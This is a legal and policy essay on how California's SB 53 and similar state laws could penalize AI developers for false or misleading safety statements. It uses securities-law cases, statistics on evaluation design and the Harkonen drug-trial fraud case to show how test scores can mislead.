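Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the company took in $1 million about every eight minutes, and the $100 million in the example about every 13 hours. If delaying a new model by a week cost the company a tenth of that week's revenue, it would lose about $129 million in sales. The lost profit would be smaller, but a lie that avoided even a short delay could plausibly be worth tens of millions of dollars.

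Fines that grow with revenue would deter large companies more effectively. Gitau and colleagues call state penalties wholly insufficient for companies of this size and suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation against a whistleblower. If the same formula applied to false statements, a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, could be fined up to $680 million. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected fine would be up to about $227 million, enough to deter a lie worth $100 million to the company even if its reputation did not suffer.

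A small maximum penalty per violation can also add up to a large total if a court counts many violations. Suppose a developer puts one false claim in its system card, repeats it in its safety framework and in two interviews, and leaves the card online for 90 days. SB 53 doesn't specify how many violations that would be. For New York, the table assumes that a court would apply the $3 million maximum for later violations to repetitions within a single case.

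| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim, however often the company repeats it | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each document or interview | 4 | $4 million | $10 million |
| Each day the system card stays online | 90 | $90 million | $268 million |

Both laws forbid a developer from *making* a false statement, wording that fits counting violations by document or interview better than counting them by day. Even penalties counted by day would fall short of the $300 million needed in the example. To reach that sum, California would have to prove 300 violations and win the maximum penalty for each, although the Act ties the amount to severity.

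Other laws set a lower maximum per violation but may let courts count many more violations. California's unfair competition law has a maximum of $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 120,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the total could reach $300 million. A company deciding what to publish can't know how a court will count violations, so a huge total deters it only to the extent that it takes the possibility seriously.

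### Court orders, contracts and personal liability

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could cost a developer more than any of these fines. Correcting a system card would cost little, but having to withhold a model until someone had tested it properly could cost a large company hundreds of millions of dollars in a few weeks. Florida has asked for an even stronger order, one that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

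Losing contracts could also hurt a developer, particularly contracts with governments, which can make accurate safety information a condition of purchase. If a developer lied to win a federal contract, the False Claims Act might apply, and an employee who reported the lie could claim a share of the money recovered. Such rewards seem to have worked in healthcare, but in AI they would cover only statements connected with government business.

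All these losses fall on the company, but a person decides what goes into a system card. Dyck and colleagues note that managers who own little of a company's stock may break the law for their own benefit even when the company can expect to lose from it. A manager who owns 0.1% of a developer bears about $300,000 of a $300 million loss. If releasing a model on time would earn that manager a $2 million bonus, the manager could still come out ahead by lying, even if exposure were certain, unless the manager also expected to lose the job or face punishment.

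Personal liability would address this directly, but SB 53's fine applies only to the developer. Directors of Delaware corporations can sometimes be personally liable when their companies break the law. In securities cases, insurance weakens this threat. Dyck and colleagues explain that insurers do not cover executives whom a court convicts, so defendants have a strong reason to settle before a verdict and keep their coverage. When they settle, the court never decides whether they lied.

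## What must be proved to show that a safety statement was unlawful?

To punish a developer for a safety statement, a state normally has to prove that the developer made it, that it was false or misleading, and that the falsehood was material. Many fraud laws also require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as knowing the statement was false. SB 53 does not mention scienter, but its good-faith exception makes the developer's state of mind relevant.

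SB 53 doesn't define any of these elements. Courts will probably look to federal securities law, where judges have interpreted very similar words for decades, although those rulings don't bind a California court reading a California statute.

Suppose that a system card contains these four sentences, all of them invented:

- "The model solved 12% of the tasks."
- "We believe the model does not reach our High threshold."
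- "We followed our framework."
- "We will not release a model that reaches Critical."

High and Critical are levels of danger that the developer defined in its safety framework.

### Silence and vague praise

One part of Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements and omissions that make a statement misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether it covers silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur, and a United Nations agency had adopted a 0.5% limit for ships. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. Its share price fell 41% when it later announced that customers were renting less storage, and an investor sued. The Court held unanimously that this part of the rule lets investors sue over a half-truth, which is a statement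 that misleads because of what it leaves out. They cannot sue under it over a "pure omission", where the company says nothing, even if another regulation required the company to disclose the fact.

SB 53's ban also requires a statement, so a court might read it the same way. If a card describes cyberattack tests and never mentions biology, it may contain no statement about biology to challenge. A large developer might still have violated its separate duty to publish summaries of its risk assessments, and that violation carries the same maximum fine. But under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the duty covers only assessments the developer conducted under its framework, so the card could omit a biology test run outside that framework.

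The legal scholar Langevoort (2025) criticizes the Supreme Court's view that silence can mislead only when someone already has a duty to speak. The Court developed that view in an insider trading case, which raises different problems from corporate disclosure. It later extended the view in a footnote that was not needed to decide the case before it. A California court could find that criticism persuasive.

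Courts also tend to reject claims over vague praise, or puffery, because a reasonable reader would not rely on it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan contrasted "mere puffery" with a chief executive's verifiable claim that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. "This is our most responsible model yet" is probably puffery, but "The model solved 12% of the tasks" is not.

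### When is a statement false or misleading?

The 12% figure is false if the developer's records show that the model solved 21% of the tasks, whether someone lied or swapped two digits by accident. The chief executive in Kagan's example would also be wrong about her televisions if a competitor had launched a sharper one a month earlier, even if she hadn't heard of it. To check the 12% figure, the state would need the list of tasks, the model's answers, the scores and a record of which version of the model took the test.

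The figure could also be accurate but misleading. Suppose the model solved 12% of the tasks on its first try and 60% within ten tries, and the card reports only the 12%. Readers would underestimate what a persistent attacker could do with the model. The state could use the ten-try results to prove that the figure was misleading, unless the card made clear that the model had only one try. The records alone may not settle whether 12% is a good measure of the model's ability, because that is a dispute about scientific method.

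An opinion is harder to prove false than a statement of fact. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing home residents, told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued over the statement. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" admits that it might not be.

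Under the *Omnicare* approach, "We believe the model does not reach our High threshold" could still be unlawful in any of these situations:

- The developer didn't believe it. An internal message or a draft of the card that rated the model High would be strong evidence.
- The developer gave a false reason. If the sentence continued "because it failed all our virus-design tests", and the model had passed one, the developer would have misstated a fact.
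- The developer lacked the basis that a reader would expect. Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. A developer would be in a similar position if it had run no relevant tests, or if its own biology team had concluded that the model reached High.

A dissenting view inside the company is not enough to prove that a safety statement was unlawful. Kagan wrote that an opinion about legality would not mislead investors by leaving out one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved it. By the same reasoning, a card could omit one junior tester's doubts if six more experienced testers disagreed with them.

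Readers can expect an opinion to have a stronger basis when the writer knows much more than they do. Kagan cited an English judge who wrote in 1884 that an opinion from the person who knows the facts best implies that those facts justify it. A developer is in that position when it writes about a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

The Court sent the question of whether Omnicare had misled anyone back to the lower courts. It warned that investors face "no small task", because they must identify specific facts about what the company did or didn't investigate. An attorney general who can subpoena test records and messages has a better chance of finding those facts.

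But proof of insincerity might not be enough either. The Court said it would not hold a company liable for an opinion the company disbelieved if the opinion happened to be correct. So if a developer privately thought its model had reached High, the state might also have to prove that the model really had.

A developer that writes "we followed our framework", without "we believe", is making a claim of fact. The claim is false if the framework required a cyberattack test before release and the developer ran the test a week after release. To prove that, the state would need the version of the framework then in force and the dates of the test and release. Employees who worked on the test would know those dates, and according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the major success of the Act's whistleblower provisions is that employees can now report a wider range of problems. The state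 would have a much harder case if the framework required only "appropriate testing", since the parties would then argue about what was appropriate.

The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it does not apply to a large developer's separate duty to comply with its framework. If a developer skipped a test its framework required, the attorney general could sue over the skipped test instead of the statement about it, and so avoid an argument over what the developer believed.

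A developer may promise "We will not release a model that reaches Critical", mean it, and later break the promise. The statement would be false when made if the developer already planned to release such a model. California's Civil Code treats a promise made without intending to keep it as a form of deceit. The best evidence of that would be a release plan or an executive's message from before the card came out. The promise could also be a half-truth, for example if the developer had already decided to make an exception for government customers.

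Federal securities law gives public companies extra protection for forward-looking statements, such as predictions and plans. In a private suit, a company generally isn't liable if it labeled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, the investor must prove that the company knew the statement was false. SB 53 has no such protection for promises or predictions, although its good-faith exception would cover many of them.

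If the promise about Critical models is part of the framework, a large developer breaks the framework by releasing one, whatever it originally intended. It could avoid this by dropping the promise before the release. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could release the model the day after dropping the promise and announce the change weeks later. A court might find that leaving the old promise online during those weeks was misleading.

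### Which facts are material?

The leading definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute over what two companies had told shareholders before a vote on selling one to the other. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this would lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact need not have changed the vote, but it must have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

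The total mix includes everything else the company disclosed. In *TSC*, the companies had not told shareholders that the buyer's president chaired the seller's board. The Court did not consider this omission obviously material, because the companies had disclosed that the buyer owned 34% of the seller and had nominated half of its directors. Similarly, if a company discloses in a system card that testers often got past a safeguard, leaving out one more successful attempt probably wouldn't be material. The omission would be very important if the company had claimed that nobody got past it.

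A catastrophe is an unlikely event with very large consequences. In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), which concerned another uncertain event, a merger, the U.S. Supreme Court weighed the probability of the event against its magnitude to assess materiality. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, and then agreed to one. The Court rejected its argument that merger talks could not be material until the companies had agreed on the price and structure of the deal.

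Suppose a developer runs a test that raises its estimate of the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 0.01% to 1%, then leaves the test out of its model card. The attack would still be unlikely, but the expected damage would rise from $1 million to $100 million. Most readers of the card would want to know about the test. In an actual case, the two sides would probably disagree about both the probability and the damage, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate either for a new model.

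Basic's defenders also argued that companies need to keep merger talks secret. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a reason for secrecy doesn't affect whether a fact matters to investors. Similarly, a developer may have good grounds to redact a result that might help attackers, as SB 53 allows, but that doesn't make the result immaterial.

Under securities law, courts judge a statement's importance from the viewpoint of a reasonable investor or shareholder. SB 53 doesn't specify whose viewpoint counts. Suppose expert virologists answer 60% of a set of laboratory questions correctly, and a card reports that the model answered 58% correctly when the true figure is 62%. An ordinary customer might not care about four percentage points, but a government biosecurity adviser might care a great deal that the model had outperformed the experts.

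The Act's findings support counting the adviser, because they state that reporting should provide "the government and the public" with accurate information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also quoted the governor's expert group, which expected disclosures to inform policymakers, outside experts and companies that build on the models. A court could adapt the general misrepresentation test mentioned in *TSC* and ask whether a reasonable person in one of those positions would consider the fact important in deciding what to do. If it considered only ordinary members of the public, developers could misreport many technical results without breaking the law, because few people would know what to do with the correct ones.

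### What did the developer know?

The state of mind a plaintiff must prove depends on the law and sometimes on who is suing. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the president of a small brokerage had cheated its customers, who sued the brokerage's auditor for failing to notice. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a private suit under Rule 10b-5 required an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, so carelessness was not enough. Lower courts have generally accepted recklessness as well.

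Investors must also overcome this obstacle early in a case. A 1995 statute, which the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd* (2007), requires their complaint to set out specific facts pointing to scienter. The judge compares the guilty and innocent explanations of those facts. The Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fraud* (2007) explains that the guilty explanation must be "cogent" and at least as compelling as any innocent one.

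Suppose investors learn that a card reported 12% when the records show 21%. A typing error is at least as likely as a lie, so a judge might dismiss their suit before they could demand the company's internal messages. An email in which an engineer pointed out the mistake before publication would make the case that the company lied much stronger, but investors would rarely have one at that stage unless an employee had given it to them.

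Other laws are less demanding. In *Aaron v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1980), according to LexPlug's summary, the Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5 but not under two other antifraud provisions. One of these forbids obtaining money by means of an untrue statement. The Court reasoned that this provision's wording concerns the effect of the conduct rather than the intent behind it.

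| Law | Who can sue | What the plaintiff must prove about state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, section 11 (documents filed before a sale of securities) | Buyers of the securities | Nothing, when suing the company that issued them |
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors and the SEC | Scienter |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(2) and (3) | The SEC | Scienter is not required |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Unsettled, because of the good-faith exception |

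### California's good-faith exception

SB 53's exception covers only statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so California can punish a careless developer without proving that anyone lied. In this respect, the ban is stricter than Rule 10b-5 but more lenient than section 11, under which a company is liable even for an innocent mistake.

In the example of the swapped digits, a court could well find the statement reasonable if two employees had compared the figure with the test records and both missed the error. If nobody had checked the figure, and the developer had used it to justify releasing the model, the statement would still be honest but probably not reasonable.

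The exception depends on whether the statement "was reasonable", which suggests that a court should judge the statement by what the developer knew, or should have known, at the time. An attack discovered in June would not make a careful claim from January unreasonable. Repeating the claim in July would be a new statement, which the developer would have to justify given the attack. It's less clear whether leaving the January claim online counts as repeating it.

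Good faith is also hard to apply to a large company. The person who writes the card may believe the 12% figure while a tester at the same company knows it is wrong. If only the writer's belief counts, a company could protect itself by keeping its writers poorly informed. But a court might treat that as evidence of bad faith, or find it unreasonable to publish the figure without asking the testers.

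SB 53 does not specify who must prove that the exception for sincere and reasonable statements applies. Courts often put the burden on the party claiming an exception, and the enacted wording, that the ban "does not apply" to such statements, supports doing so here. But the committee's September analysis describes the clause as clarifying that a sincere and reasonable statement does not count as materially false or misleading. On that reading, the attorney general would have to prove that the statement was made in bad faith or was unreasonable.

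The legislature did assign burdens of proof elsewhere in the Act. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee anyway. A developer could argue that the legislature would have written a similar rule for false statements if it had wanted developers to carry the burden.

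Who bears the burden of proof would decide cases in which the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. If a developer kept poor records and a judge could not tell whether its testing had been reasonable, the side with the burden would lose. Putting the burden on developers would give them a reason to keep good records, which they are in the best position to do. New York and Illinois have copied the exception, so courts in the three states could disagree about who bears the burden.

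"Reasonable" is hard to define without accepted standards for testing. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, but doesn't specify which are good enough. A court could compare a developer's work with the developer's own framework, its competitors' methods, published research and its experts' advice. Another model is the substantiation rule in consumer-protection law, which requires a company to have adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it.

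Judging developers against each other could excuse poor testing if it is common. If every company gave its models only one try at each task, a company that did the same could defend its testing as normal. American courts have rejected that defense in negligence cases. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, even though few other tug owners supplied them. A California court could likewise decide that the whole AI industry tests too little, but a judge would need expert witnesses to explain what better testing would involve.

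Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) recommends that any federal law let government agencies set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. If an official standard required developers to give a model ten tries at each test task, a developer that allowed only one and reported that its model was harmless would find it much harder to defend that statement as reasonable.

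## Can a test result be false when the developer chose the test and nobody can repeat it?

A score that matches the developer's records can still give readers the wrong idea of what the model can do, but proving that a score is misleading is much harder than proving that it was misreported. The developer may have tested the model in a way that made a low score likely, and may have had honest reasons for doing so.

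### The choices behind a score

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks. To produce that number, people at the company had to decide:

- which tasks to set, since harder tasks give a lower score
- which version of the model to test, since a version trained to refuse dangerous requests will fail tasks that an earlier version could solve
- how much elicitation to do, such as writing better prompts, supplying software tools or giving the model extra training
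- how many tries to allow at each task
- who or what would grade the answers, and how strictly
- what score would count as dangerous, and whether to fix that threshold before seeing the results
- which runs to report, if they ran the test more than once

These choices can greatly change a score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions, and each model tried each version four times. On the strictest measure, a model passed a group only if all 16 answers were correct.

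Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% on this measure when the researchers set it to reason briefly and 68% when they let it reason at length. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63%, but would have scored 67% if the researchers had not counted refusals as failures. The choice of grader mattered less. An AI model graded the answers, and a second model, reviewing those marked wrong, flagged only 3% as possibly right.

A developer has to make the same choices when it tests for dangerous abilities, which these tests don't measure. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell how much of it comes from the model and how much from the settings.

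### One try or ten?

If a model has a 12% chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten tries is

1 − (1 − 0.12)^10 ≈ 0.72

The same model could score 12% or 72%, depending on how many tries the developer allows. The higher figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying and tell when an attempt has worked, as someone breaking into a computer usually can.

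However, the formula assumes that the model finds every task equally hard. If the model always solves the same 12 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 88, it will still score 12% after ten tries. A one-try average of 12% is therefore compatible with any ten-try score from 12% to 72%, and only a ten-try test can show where the model falls in that range.

Results from Kelly and colleagues show how far off the formula can be. GPT-6 Luna answered 74.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. If all the questions had been equally hard for it, it would have answered 99.6% correctly at least once in four tries. The actual figure was 85.4%, because the model kept failing many of the same questions.

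A safeguard should be judged by how reliably it works over repeated tries. The five best models in the study answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right 16 times out of 16. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict measure, because one mistake failed a whole group of 16.

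Suppose a filter blocks 98% of requests for weapon-making instructions. If each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. The developer could truthfully report the 98%, and many readers would find it reassuring. Figures for repeated attempts are harder to find. In an illustrative sample of models in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 70% had results for a single attack attempt, but only 20% had results for 100 attempts.

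### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose a developer treats a score of 20% or more as a warning sign, and its model solves 15 of 100 tasks. The model's true success rate on tasks of that kind may still be 20% or more, because the score depends partly on luck. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different score.

Statisticians express the uncertainty in a measured success rate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For 15 successes in 100 tasks, the interval runs from roughly 9% to 23%, so the result doesn't establish that the true rate is below 20%.

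| Tasks solved | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 33 | 15% | 7% to 31% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 23% |
| 60 of 400 | 15% | 12% to 19% |

The statement "The model scored 15%" would be true for all three tests, but only the test with 400 tasks supports the inference that the model is below the developer's 20% threshold. The other two tests are weak evidence for it.

Selective reporting makes the problem worse. A model whose true success rate is 20% will solve 15 or fewer of 100 tasks about 13% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times with new tasks and reports only the lowest score, the chance of reporting 15% or less rises to about 50%. The published score would match the record of a real test, but readers would need to know about the other four to interpret it.

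### What developers leave out

Few studies have compared what developers publish about dangerous-capability tests with what a reader would need to know. The most detailed is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025). They used STREAM, a checklist that experts from government, companies and research groups helped develop, to examine the chemical and biological tests in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025.

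All three reports missed the same seven of the 23 items assessed. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what combination of results would have led the company to a different conclusion about the model's danger. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether a company would have called its model safe whatever the tests showed.

The o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI used a multiple-choice virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%. This suggested that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the models had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. It would be difficult to call the 59% false or dishonest, because OpenAI had disclosed the format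 and SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after the report came out. But a reader who relied on the 59% would have missed an improvement in a dangerous skill.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

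Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether it tested simple facts or the kind of planning that would help someone build a weapon. With so few questions, even an accurate score leaves wide uncertainty, as the first row of the table above shows.

Developers have also differed over which version of a model to test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that Google had reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place, whereas OpenAI had tested a version of o1 that rarely refused. DeepSeek and Alibaba had reported no details of either kind of test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that results from a safeguarded model understate how dangerous it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

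These reviews cover early reports, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. But *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present complete documentation as evidence of a test's quality, when it shows only that they described the test fully.

### A failed drug trial and a press release

Drug companies face similar choices when they test their products, and courts have had to decide when a favorable account of a clinical trial becomes fraud. The best-known case is the prosecution of Scott Harkonen, chief executive of the biotechnology company InterMune. Much of the account below comes from the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013), which presents the prosecution's side but cites the court record throughout.

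InterMune's main product was Actimmune, a drug approved for two rare childhood diseases. Harkonen wanted to sell it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Treatment would cost each patient about $50,000 a year, and he told his sales staff that the market was worth $2.5 billion.

The company ran a trial in which neither patients nor researchers knew who got Actimmune and who got a placebo. The researchers wrote down their goals and method of analysis before anyone could see the results. The main goal was to keep patients alive without their lungs getting worse. Survival ranked seventh among ten secondary goals, partly because the researchers expected too few deaths for a reliable comparison.

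The trial missed all 11 goals. InterMune judged each result by its p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug does nothing. The company had decided that only a p-value of 0.05 or lower would count as statistically significant. The p-value for the main goal was 0.52. Fewer patients taking Actimmune had died, but the p-value for that difference was 0.084, which was also too high.

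InterMune's chief statistician then looked at patients whose lungs were in relatively good condition. When that gave a better result, Harkonen ordered him to divide the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, then combine the mild and moderate groups. According to testimony, Harkonen said the statistician would "cut that data and slice it" until they got the results they wanted.

| Analysis | Planned before the results? | p-value |
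|---|---|---|
| Survival without worsening lungs (the main goal) | Yes | 0.52 |
| Survival, all patients | Yes, ranked seventh of ten secondary goals | 0.084 |
| Survival, patients with relatively good lung function | No | 0.024 |
| Survival, mild and moderate cases combined | No | 0.004 |

In the final group, 6 of the 126 patients taking Actimmune had died, compared with 21 of the 128 taking the placebo. That is about 70% fewer deaths. But among the patients with severe disease, those taking Actimmune had died more often.

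A p-value of 0.004 is much weaker evidence if someone has searched for it. Thomas Fleming, a statistician who chaired the outside committee monitoring the trial, compared this to judging a marksman who has hit a target, which requires knowing how many shots the marksman took. If researchers compare a useless drug with a placebo in ten independent ways, there is a 40% chance that at least one comparison will fall below 0.05. *Bad statistics* (2012), a blog post about the case, makes the general point that reporting such a result as if researchers had planned the comparison can misstate its significance.

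In August 2002, InterMune issued a press release headlined "InterMune Announces Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF" and claimed in it that the drug reduced deaths by 70% in mild to moderate cases. The company admitted that the trial had missed its main goal, but did not mention that it had also missed all ten secondary goals, or that the 70% figure came from an analysis devised after the results were in.

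Harkonen had heard from Fleming, from InterMune's chief medical officer and from an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the survival finding was unreliable. He told his statistician not to send the FDA every analysis, because the company did not want to look as if it was searching for a better result. He also kept complete drafts of the press release away from anyone with a clinical or statistical background, and let the company's lawyer believe that such people had reviewed it. Outsiders could not check the claim because InterMune had not published the data.

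InterMune agreed in 2006 to pay nearly $37 million to settle charges over its marketing of the drug, according to the Department of Justice's *Former InterMune Ceo Sentenced for False & Misleading Statements*. In 2009 a jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications) and acquitted him of misbranding the drug. Prosecutors had asked for ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to FDA Law Blog's *First Amendment Argument Fails in Appeal of Wire Fraud Conviction*. The judge gave him three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, plus 200 hours of community service and a $20,000 fine.

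Harkonen appealed, arguing that the government had punished him for a scientific opinion. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, affirmed his conviction and sentence in *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013). The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in *Harkonen v. United States* (2013). He then asked the courts to set the conviction aside because his lawyers had not called the expert witnesses they had prepared, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against him in *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2017). President Donald Trump pardoned him on January 19, 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *Pardons Granted by President Donald J. Trump (2017-2021)*.

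Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013) notes that a later trial found Actimmune worked no better than a placebo, but that finding did not decide the case. The jury had to find that Harkonen intended to deceive, and he could have been guilty even if the drug had later been shown to save lives, because he had misrepresented what the earlier trial showed.

### When a disagreement about method is not a lie

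In *United States v. W. Harkonen*, the appeals court accepted that "genuine debates of any sort are, by definition, not fraudulent", but did not explain how to recognize a genuine debate. It added that a statement can be fraudulent without being literally false.

Harkonen might have been able to show that experts disagreed about his claim. At sentencing, his lawyers submitted statements from experts who thought a survival benefit was a defensible inference from the data. The government replied that InterMune had presented the benefit as proven, and that the jury had never heard from those experts. A different defense might have led to a different verdict. The appeals court's opinion is also unpublished, so later courts don't have to follow it.

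The same court had ruled for a drug company in *In re Rigel Pharmaceuticals* (2012), six months before it ruled against Harkonen. Investors argued that Rigel had used the wrong statistical method to report a trial of an arthritis drug, and that a better method would have made the results look weaker. The court held that a disagreement about statistical method or study design was not enough to make the company's statements false. The investors had not claimed that Rigel misreported the results of the method it used.

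In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a company sued a competitor over a journal article comparing death rates among premature babies treated with rival lung drugs. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, dismissed the false advertising claim, holding that authors who describe their data and methods accurately are not liable for conclusions on which there is "legitimate ongoing scientific disagreement". The Department of Justice distinguished the case from Harkonen's by noting that the article had openly discussed the weaknesses of its method, including its use of past records instead of a new trial.

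*Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016) went further in protecting a company that disclosed little. FDA officials had told Sanofi's subsidiary Genzyme that they were concerned about the design of its multiple sclerosis drug trials, which were not fully blinded. The companies told investors they were optimistic about approval without mentioning this concern, and the FDA at first rejected the drug. The Second Circuit ruled for the companies, applying the *Omnicare* rule that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The trial design was public, and the court expected sophisticated investors to know that the FDA prefers fully blinded trials.

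The companies that won had made debatable choices, but they had not hidden or misdescribed how they ran their studies. Harkonen had hidden the search that produced his result. If courts treat AI tests the same way, a developer will usually be safe if it discloses a debatable choice accurately, but at risk if it hides or misdescribes it.

| Choice | Probably lawful | Possibly misleading |
|---|---|---|
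| One try per task | The developer reports the score as a one-try result | The developer knows that the model succeeds within ten tries, and writes that it "cannot" do the tasks |
| Testing with safeguards on | The developer states which version it tested | The developer uses refusals as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge |
| Several runs of a test | The developer reports the average and the range | The developer presents the lowest score as if it came from the only run |
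| A danger threshold | The developer explains why it changed the threshold | The developer raises the threshold after seeing the score, and writes that it fixed the threshold in advance |

A developer that admits one weakness may still be penalized for a misleading statement. InterMune disclosed that its trial had missed the main goal, but readers couldn't tell that the favorable result came from repeated searches of the data. In its brief, the government cited a 1948 Supreme Court ruling that an advertisement can be misleading as a whole even if every sentence in it is true.

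A single alarming result can also matter when the average score is low. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court held that reports of harm from a drug could be material even if they were too few to be statistically significant. Likewise, a developer might report that its model failed 98 of 100 weapons tasks but omit that one of the two successes was a complete, workable plan. A government biosecurity adviser would want to know about that plan.

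The drug cases are only a rough guide to SB 53, because they arose under other laws. Prosecutors had to prove that Harkonen intended to defraud, but a developer that carelessly reported the lowest of five scores might violate SB 53 without committing fraud.

But the drug cases also suggest how a developer could publish weak evidence with little legal risk. It could give a model one try at each task, with no software tools, describe those conditions precisely and report a score of 12%. A court might well find nothing false or misleading in that report. An expert would see that the test revealed little about what the model could do with more tries and with tools, but most other readers would probably remember only the 12%.

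Prosecutors also had evidence against Harkonen that they would often lack against an AI developer. InterMune had written down its goals before the results came in, so anyone could compare the plan with the press release and see that the company had changed its target. If a developer never writes down what result would count as dangerous, prosecutors have no earlier plan to compare with its conclusion. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets some thresholds internally in advance and that Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. They recommend that developers announce beforehand what evidence would point to a higher level of risk, without being bound by it.

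### Why outsiders can't rerun the test

If a company exaggerates the strength of a steel beam, an engineer can buy one and break it, but someone who doubts a score in a system card often can't access the same model or tasks.

The model may be unavailable because developers test some versions they never release and withdraw old models when they replace them. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but by the time they ran the final test, Google had withdrawn it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anyone who requested 3.5 Flash to check an earlier score would have been testing a different model.

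The developer may have tested a version of the model without safeguards, even if the public can use a model with the same name. Suppose the developer reports that the version without safeguards solved 40% of a set of biology tasks, and an outsider finds that the public version solves 5%. The outsider can't tell whether the developer's figure is wrong or the safeguards explain the difference.

Developers also have good reasons to keep test questions secret. If questions appear online, later models may learn the answers during training, and the test will no longer measure ability. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. Questions about weapons could also show an attacker which problems to solve.

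Publishing the model's answers could be even more dangerous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that full transcripts of internal tests would help outside evaluators verify the reported results and find mistakes in the method, but could also reveal hazardous information. It suggests redacting sensitive details that are not essential to the result. Some developers also reserve the right to withhold commercial information. In one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer promises to publish evaluation results, but with care to protect "commercially sensitive information". Readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage contains hazardous information or a result that would embarrass the developer.

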